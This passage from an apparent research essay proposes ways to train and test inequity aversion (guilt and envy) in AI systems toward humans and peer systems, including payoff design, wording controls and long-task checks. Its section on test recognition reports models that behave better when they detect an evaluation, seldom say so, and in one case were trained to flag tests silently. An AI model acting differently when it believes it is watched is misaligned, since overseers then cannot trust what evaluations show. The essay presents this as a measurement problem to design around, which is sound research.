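A developer who wants an AI system to be fair to humans could train it to dislike both having less than they do (envy) and having more (guilt). The system would then have a reason to notice when a human's share was small, even in situations that no rule had anticipated, and the reason would be stronger when the gap was larger. It would also refuse to be exploited. But envy would give it a motive to reduce what humans have. In a version of Harvest run by Mohamed and colleagues, seven inequity-averse agents that could see each other's true rewards nearly stopped harvesting or fired at one another, and ended with a combined return of −1,935. Envy can also make people less willing to help. In *Guilt and Fairness*, Stringhi (2026) found that generous choices in a trust game fell by about half when one player started with twice as much, and the second player's dislike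 of being behind appears to explain much of the drop.

Guilt without envy avoids this problem, and GPT-4o's estimates suggest that a language model can come close to it. For a system A with humans as its only reference group, the function could be

$$U_A = x_A - \frac{\beta}{m}\sum_{h}\max(x_A - x_h,\,0)$$

where the sum runs over m humans and β is A's guilt. Because peer systems are not in the sum, adding more of them can't dilute the weight on humans. In the earlier example with three peers, A left a human at 2 because the human was only one of four others. With this function and a guilt of 0.6, that outcome is worth 8 − 3.6 = 4.4 to A, so A chooses equality at 7.

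Even so, each added human makes A less willing to share with any one of them. If A is ahead of all m humans and gives one of them a unit, A's lead shrinks by 2 over that person and by 1 over each of the rest. A benefits from the gift only if β(m + 1)/m exceeds 1, so its guilt, β, must exceed m/(m + 1). That threshold is 0.5 with one human and about 0.91 with ten. If guilt exceeds 1, A would rather throw its own units away than stay ahead. Agents trained with too strong a penalty on being ahead have done something similar, refusing to eat available apples. A developer who wanted A to share with ten people would therefore have to keep its guilt between about 0.91 and 1.

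Agents with guilt are also easy to exploit. In Cleanup, they succeeded only when nearly all agents had guilt, because otherwise the others could eat while the guilty ones cleaned. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge (2025)* notes a similar pattern in language models, where moral constraints encourage cooperation but can let selfish partners exploit the model. A fixed rule of refusing very low offers would protect the system without requiring envy and, judging by Song's model, could also benefit other people.

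In *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, Mehta and Shah (2026) trained agents not to harm a partner by gambling, which is useful but differs from inequity aversion. They penalised an agent when its gamble left the partner with less than the gamble's average payout. The penalty ignored the agent's own payoff, so the agent could be far ahead of its partner without being penalised. Mehta and Shah set the size of the penalty from data on people's happiness, and the trained agents chose the safe option 46 percent of the time, close to the human rate of 48 percent. However, the estimate behind the penalty was statistically indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.44), and they trained each version only once.

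Training could also aim for impartiality between humans. This suits a system that allocates hospital beds or reviews applications and receives no share itself. The developer also doesn't have to decide what counts as a payoff for an AI system. But this aim can work poorly when the system can take something for itself. Suppose the payoffs to A and two humans are (8, 1, 1) in one outcome and (6, 6, 4) in another. A system that cares about its own payoff and about equality between the humans prefers the first on both counts, although both humans do far better in the second. If A instead has a guilt parameter of 0.6 toward the humans, it values the outcomes at 3.8 and 5.4 and chooses the second.

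What counts as an impartial split also depends on who is included as a claimant. If the system treats nine peer systems and one human as equal claimants, the human gets a tenth of whatever is being divided.

A rule about humans would be the easiest of the four to state and to check. It might forbid the system to leave a human with less than a peer system would get in the same position. An auditor could look for violations in a record of the system's decisions without estimating any coefficients, and the rule would hold whether the sum was $10 or $10,000. The agents in Wang's experiment behaved as if they had such a rule. But it protects only those whom the system believes to be human, and it can fail in ways that guilt doesn't. The system could obey by reducing its peers' shares to the human's level, which helps nobody. It might also give up a hundred units to raise a human's share by one,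 because the rule doesn't limit how much it can give up.

Combining a rule that sets a minimum for humans with guilt about inequality above that minimum looks more promising than any of these aims alone. The minimum would hold even if training left the guilt too weak, and the guilt would cover gaps the rule missed. Nobody appears to have trained a model this way, so it is unknown whether both would survive training together.

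### Agents that act for one user

All of this assumes that the system has a payoff of its own. An agent that negotiates a rent or shops for its user mostly handles the user's money, so $x_A$ is most naturally read as the user's payoff. Guilt would then make the agent generous at the user's expense. If the agent could secure 80 units for its user and leave 20 for the landlord, a guilt above 0.5 would lead it to settle for 50 each. Many users would not want that and would switch to an agent without guilt.

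Without any guilt toward the human on the other side, an AI bargainer has no reason to take less than it can get, and it never tires. Gu's models already demanded more when they acted for a human than when they acted for themselves. Anthropic's instruction to be considerate toward the other side without representing its interests rules out deceiving a landlord, for example, but sets no minimum for the landlord's share.

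Loyal agents can also harm their own users when those users share a resource. As in Harvest, whatever one agent takes reduces what will be left for all, so agents that each take as much as they can for one user may leave every user worse off. An agent with humans in its reference group might still help deplete the resource as long as its user wasn't getting ahead of the others, because inequity aversion doesn't discourage outcomes that are equally bad for everyone.

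A single agent that serves everyone can simply treat all the claimants impartially, because they are all its users. But people with competing interests would have to agree to share it, and a user who expects to bargain better than average has a reason to refuse. If each side keeps its own agent, limits on what agents may do to the other party would have to bind all of them, because a developer that limited only its own agents would leave them negotiating against agents without limits.

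## A test that would show whom an AI system compares itself with

Whichever of these aims a developer chooses, someone has to check whether the training worked. In the existing money games, a gift to a human could come from guilt, deference, fear of rejection or a habit of splitting evenly, rather than inequity aversion. The test proposed here, which nobody has run yet, combines controls from animal research with measurements from experimental economics.

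### Measuring guilt and envy for each partner

To measure guilt, an experimenter offers the model two divisions. In one, written (8, 2), the model gets 8 units and its partner gets 2. In the other, (s, s), both get the same amount. The experimenter raises s in small steps from 0 to 10 and notes where the model switches to the equal split. Under the Fehr-Schmidt function, (8, 2) is worth 8 − 6β and (s, s) is worth s, so at the switch

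$$\beta = \frac{8-s}{6}$$

Suppose a model switches at 5 with an AI partner and at 6.5 with a human. Its guilt is then 0.5 toward the AI system and 0.25 toward the human. It would give up 3 units to be equal with the AI system, but only 1.5 to be equal with the human.

This is a variant of the modified dictator game that Blanco and colleagues used. They avoided estimating guilt from ultimatum offers because those offers depend partly on fear of rejection. In their data, enough responders demanded a high share that even a proposer with no guilt would have done best to offer half. *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* bases its guilt estimate of 0.54 for Gemma on ultimatum offers, so the estimate may partly reflect caution about rejection.

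Measuring envy requires a choice in which the partner is ahead. The mirror image, (2, 8), works poorly. It is worth 2 − 6α, and because s can't go below 0, the experimenter couldn't measure any envy above 1/3. Starting from (5, 8) raises that limit to 5/3. This division is worth 5 − 3α, so at the switch

$$\alpha = \frac{5-s}{3}$$

A model that switches at 3.5 has an envy of 0.5, since it gives up 1.5 units to take 4.5 from its partner. The partner has made no offer, so the model can't be punishing a stingy one, as a responder in the ultimatum game might.

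Envy can also be negative. A model that switches only at 6.5 has an envy of −0.5, because it gives up as much as 1.5 units to leave its partner ahead. Kerschbamer (2015), in *The Geometry of Distributional Preferences and a Non-Parametric Identification Approach*, sorted people into nine types by how they treated a partner who had less and one who had more. Fewer than a quarter fitted any form of inequality aversion. Apart from selfish people, the most common types helped a poorer partner and either helped or were indifferent to a richer one. Generosity to a poorer partner is therefore weak evidence of inequity aversion unless the experimenter also measures how the same model treats a richer one.

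### What to vary

The experimenter would vary four things independently:

- **The partner** is a human, another copy of the same model, a model from a different developer, or an account that belongs to nobody. The ownerless account replaces the empty cage and the cardboard box of the animal experiments.
- **The distributor**, who sets the two options and gains nothing from them, is a human, an AI system or a random device.
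- **The better reward** either goes to the partner or is merely visible. In the second case, the model and the partner both get 5, and the prompt mentions 3 more units that go to nobody.
- **The account** is the model's own or that of a user whom the model advises.

Animal researchers rarely varied the distributor and the partner together. Only two of the 23 studies in the meta-analysis by Ritov and colleagues included both a human and a machine distributor.

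This is easier with language models, as the random device used by Kumar and colleagues shows. They also found that "human" is too broad a label for a partner. After reading that a partner had returned money generously ten times, models trained on hostile stories about AI users sent $7.30 to a partner described simply as a person, but $3.70 to one described as a regular user of AI assistants. The test should therefore describe its human partners in several ways.

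A reward is visible to a language model if the prompt mentions it, and the mention alone can change the model's choice. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) reports an experiment in which twelve models chose between investments. Adding a third, plainly worse investment changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original two to the other. In the proposed test, the condition with 3 unclaimed units would show how much of any apparent envy comes from the mention of a larger reward.

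The advice condition removes the model's own payoff. If the model recommends the same switch points to a user as it chooses for itself, it is probably applying a general norm about how people should divide things. If the switch points differ, the model's own payoff affects its choices.

### What four hypotheses predict

The table gives the value of s at which a model playing for itself would switch under each hypothesis. The values are based on guilt and envy both being 0.5 for a model that compares itself with a partner. The deferential model instead values a human's payoff as much as its own, whoever is ahead.

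| Unequal option and partner | Compares with humans and AI alike | Compares with peer systems only | Defers to humans without comparing | Compares with nobody |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 2), human | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| (8, 2), AI system | 5 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| (5, 8), human | 3.5 | 5 | 6.5 | 5 |
| (5, 8), AI system | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 |
| (8, 2), ownerless account | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| (5, 8), ownerless account | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
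| (5, 5) with 3 more units in view, any partner | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

As in the earlier examples, comparison and deference lead to different choices only when the human has more. In that case, a model that compares itself with humans switches at 3.5, while a deferential one accepts a loss to keep the human ahead and switches at 6.5. The choices with an AI partner then distinguish a model that compares itself only with peer systems from one that compares itself with nobody.

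All four hypotheses predict the same switch points in the last three rows. A model that switches at 5 instead of 8 with the ownerless account prefers equal numbers, and the experimenter should subtract that effect from its apparent guilt toward humans and AI systems. A model that accepts less than 5 when the extra units are only in view is reacting to units it can see but not have, whatever its partner gets. The hypotheses also predict no difference between distributors. If a model gives up units only when a human set the options, it is reacting to how that human treated it.

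A model could also have guilt without envy, as GPT-4o roughly did in the experiments by Lu and colleagues. With a human partner, such a model would switch at 5 in both choices, which still distinguishes it from the deferential model. A model with a rule never to have more than a human might look similar, but values of s below 2 separate the two. Choosing (1, 1) over (8, 2) leaves both parties worse off, so a model with guilt below 1 would choose (8, 2), while a model that followed the rule strictly would choose (1, 1).

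When a model is paired with a copy of itself, its choices can be mistaken for inequity aversion. A model that treats its copy's units as its own would maximise the total, so it would prefer (s, s) to (8, 2) once s passed 5, just as a model with a guilt of 0.5 would. The second choice distinguishes maximising the total from inequity aversion, because the total-maximising model would switch at 6.5 and a model with envy would switch below 5. Including a model from another developer also shows whether the reference group is AI systems in general or only the model's own family.

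These choices involve one partner at a time, so they can't show how much a human counts when peer systems are present. To measure that, the experimenter can have the model choose between (8, 8, 2) and (s, s, s), with payoffs going to the model, another AI system and a human, in that order. If the human has weight w, the first option is worth 8 − 6βw to the model, where β is its guilt toward a human, measured in the two-party choice. Suppose β was 0.5. The human's weight is then 0.5, equal to the other AI system's, if the model switches options at s = 6.5, but only 0.2 if it switches at s = 7.4.

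### What counts as a payoff for a model

The units must be something the model will give up other things to get, and imaginary dollars may not qualify.

Many experiments rely on invented payoffs. In *Beyond Mimicry* (2025), models picked 1, 2 or 3 and supposedly earned that many points, but picking 3 also brought a period of shutdown or human oversight. The prompt told the models that their goal was to maximise points, so it set both the value of the points and the downside of the shutdown. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) acknowledges a similar objection to its own tests, in which different actions earned different numbers of coins. The models may have just picked a high-coin or a low-coin action, without weighing the coins against what they otherwise preferred. The researchers think the differences between models make this less likely.

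A better payoff is relief from tedious work. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models a choice between a shorter and a longer version of a task, then had them do the one they chose. Some tasks were tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically or converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues or metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same length of output, models usually chose the shorter version more often for the tedious ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models. This result doesn't show that tedium feels bad to a model, but the test doesn't require that.

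In the proposed test, the model and its partner could each start with ten batches of temperature conversions, and each unit would spare its recipient one batch. Under (8, 2), the model would do two batches and the partner eight, while under (5, 5), each would do five. Both would then have to complete their remaining batches. Before adding a partner, the experimenter should check that the model chooses fewer batches for itself when nobody else is involved.

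This payoff has two problems when the partner is human. A model trained to be helpful may treat the human's conversions as its job, although the (5, 8) choice should reveal this deference. A batch also takes a person much longer than a model, so equal numbers of batches impose unequal burdens. The experimenter could tell the model how long each batch takes its partner and vary that time. If the switch point moves, the model is comparing burdens and not just counting batches.

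Other payoffs suit other purposes:

- **Computing time** matters to a model that needs it to finish a task. A human could spend the same credits on an AI tool, which partly answers Zhuang and colleagues' question of what resource would be useful to both.
- **Task success** is probably closest to what training rewards. The model and its partner could share a limited number of test runs for two separate programs, so that each run one of them uses leaves the other with less chance of succeeding.
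- **Money** works only if the model can spend it on something it demonstrably chooses, such as computing time.
- **Continued operation** is the worst candidate. A threat of shutdown is usually fictional, and developers train models specifically on how to respond to one, so the choices would reveal more about that training than about fairness.

A result from only one kind of payoff is not convincing. If the system compares itself with the same group when the payoffs are chores and when they are computing time, that would be much better evidence than if it did so only with imaginary dollars.

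### Famous games, option order and wording

Models are familiar with the standard economic games. When Araujo and Uhlig asked for reasons, some models cited the Nash equilibrium (a standard concept in game theory) or recommended "tit-for-tat", a strategy for repeated games, although their game had only one round. Dividing chores looks less like a textbook exercise, and the experimenter can also change the numbers. If a model switches between an unequal option (a, b) that puts it ahead and an equal option (s, s), its guilt is (a − s)/(a − b). A model with a guilt of 0.5 should therefore switch at s = 5 when the unequal option is (8, 2) and at s = 19 when it is (31, 7). A model repeating a lesson about fair splits would choose the equal option whatever the value of s.

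The order of the options can distort a switch point. Buchanan and Foster offered twelve models two identical investments, and nine scored below 0.1 on an index where 1 means treating the two alike. Position has the most influence when a model is nearly indifferent, as it is around its switch point. Suppose a model with a guilt of 0.5 favours whichever option comes first as if it were worth 1 extra unit. It will switch at 6 when the unequal option comes first and at 4 when the equal option does, which gives guilt estimates of 0.33 and 0.67. Buchanan and Foster presented every pair in both orders and averaged the strength of preference. The same method here would recover the correct switch point of 5.

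They also found that models' choices were otherwise orderly. The models never preferred an investment with a lower return and a higher risk, and they rarely preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. For models with published weights, the researchers measured the strength of a preference from the scores a model assigns to its possible next words. This avoids the need for repeated sampling, but it captures an answer given without reasoning, which may not match what a current model chooses after reasoning.

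A forced choice can make a model appear to have a preference when it has none. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when asked which of two values mattered more. The models gave one of these answers in at least 48 percent of comparisons, and some did so every time. The proposed test should include a version that allows those answers. A model with a real switch point should give neutral answers mainly around that point. If a model's neutral answers are spread evenly over all values of s, the experimenter has no coefficient to report.

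The wording of the instructions is also a source of error, so the experimenter should write many versions and change only the partner within each. If the difference between guilt toward humans and guilt toward AI systems has a standard deviation of 0.2 across versions, averaging over sixteen versions would give a standard error of 0.05, small enough to detect the gap between 0.5 and 0.25 in the worked example.

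### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better than usual when it detects that it is being tested. With human partners, it would presumably become more generous and protest less. Its guilt toward humans would then appear higher than it is and its envy lower, so researchers could mistake a model that compares itself with humans for one that defers to them.

Researchers can't rely on the model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent of tests, while Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent. But Opus 4.6 spontaneously mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent for Opus 4.5.

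Donnelly and colleagues then trained the model Qwen3.5-27B to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without discussing this in its reasoning. The symbol appeared in 99.7 percent of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and in 14.8 percent of answers to ordinary user requests. A fairness test that reads like an exam is therefore easy to recognise. In one set of longer tasks where the model acted as an agent, the symbol almost never appeared, but it didn't appear there even when the prompt announced a test, so its absence isn't evidence that models fail to recognise such tests.

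The best available answer is to vary whether the model believes it is being evaluated. In the same experiment, telling the model that it was being evaluated raised the symbol's frequency on a set of harmful requests from 5 to 94 percent. An experimenter could run the fairness test with no statement, with a statement that it is an evaluation, and with a statement that it is real use. If the evaluation statement increases guilt toward humans, the version with no statement probably overstates that guilt too, at least when the model guesses that it is being tested. If guilt is similar in all three versions, undetected awareness is less of a worry.

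Researchers can also try to change the belief inside the model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) worked with six models with published weights and trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. At the best layer of each model, the probes distinguished test prompts from real users' prompts better than chance. But a prompt's probe score barely predicted whether the model would mention being tested, with correlations below 0.19. Pushing the models' internal activity toward the "test" side did make some of them talk more about being tested. Researchers could apply the same push during the fairness test to see whether a stronger internal sense of being tested changes how a model treats humans.

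### Single choices and long tasks

A model's answers in a short test may not match how it behaves at work. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) contrasts the general principles that models state with the decisions they make in concrete scenarios. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues object that those scenarios were still hypothetical, since a model that is told it controls a runaway trolley doesn't actually control one. Kumar and colleagues found a gap between answers and choices even within their own experiments, where models trained on hostile stories scored low on a trust questionnaire but sent strangers more money than the original model did.

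People are inconsistent too. According to the Fehr-Schmidt function, anyone with a guilt parameter above 0.5 should offer half in the ultimatum game. Only 18 of the 33 such people in the experiment by Blanco and colleagues did so.

The proposed test should therefore have a second stage in which nobody asks about fairness. The model would work for many hours on a software project alongside a human and another AI system, each with their own part to finish. They would share a limited supply of computing time and a stream of tedious chores. The experimenter would randomly vary who had fallen behind, and estimate guilt and envy from how the model divided the computing time and chores. If these estimates differed greatly from those in the first stage, the switch points would describe only how the model answers questions about sharing.

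A long task also lets the experimenter measure whose situation the model checks, which short choices can't show. The experimenter could put each party's remaining time and chores in a separate file that the model doesn't need to open. The model would have to look up a gap before it could adjust to it. If it regularly checked what the other AI system had but not what the human had, that would suggest that the human was outside its reference group. But it might also check for practical reasons, such as to see whether the other system was about to use up the computing time, so the human would need to be equally able to use it up.

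### What internal activity could add

If a model doesn't protest when a human is ahead, its internal activity might show whether it registers the gap. Researchers could train a probe to detect how far ahead or behind the model is when its partner is an AI system, then apply the probe to choices with a human partner. If the probe worked equally well on both, the model would at least be tracking the same kind of gap.

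A model can carry information that it never uses, so the researchers would also have to change the activity that the probe reads and see whether the model's choice changes. If the model compares itself only with peer systems, this should move the switch point for an AI partner but not for a human partner.

Researchers would need to check such results against models whose preferences are known. Buchanan and Foster trained a model toward preset levels of risk aversion, and its choices matched those levels closely. Researchers could similarly train one copy of a model to compare itself with everyone, a second to compare itself only with AI systems, and a third to defer to humans. Someone who didn't know which copy was which would then try to identify them, first from their switch points and then from their internal activity.

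The switch points should pass this check more easily than the probes. Donnelly and colleagues tried ten probes and two newer methods of reading internal activity on their trained model, and none reliably predicted when the § symbol would appear. Until a method can identify copies with known reference groups, its results on a model whose reference group is unknown should be given little weight compared with the model's behavior.
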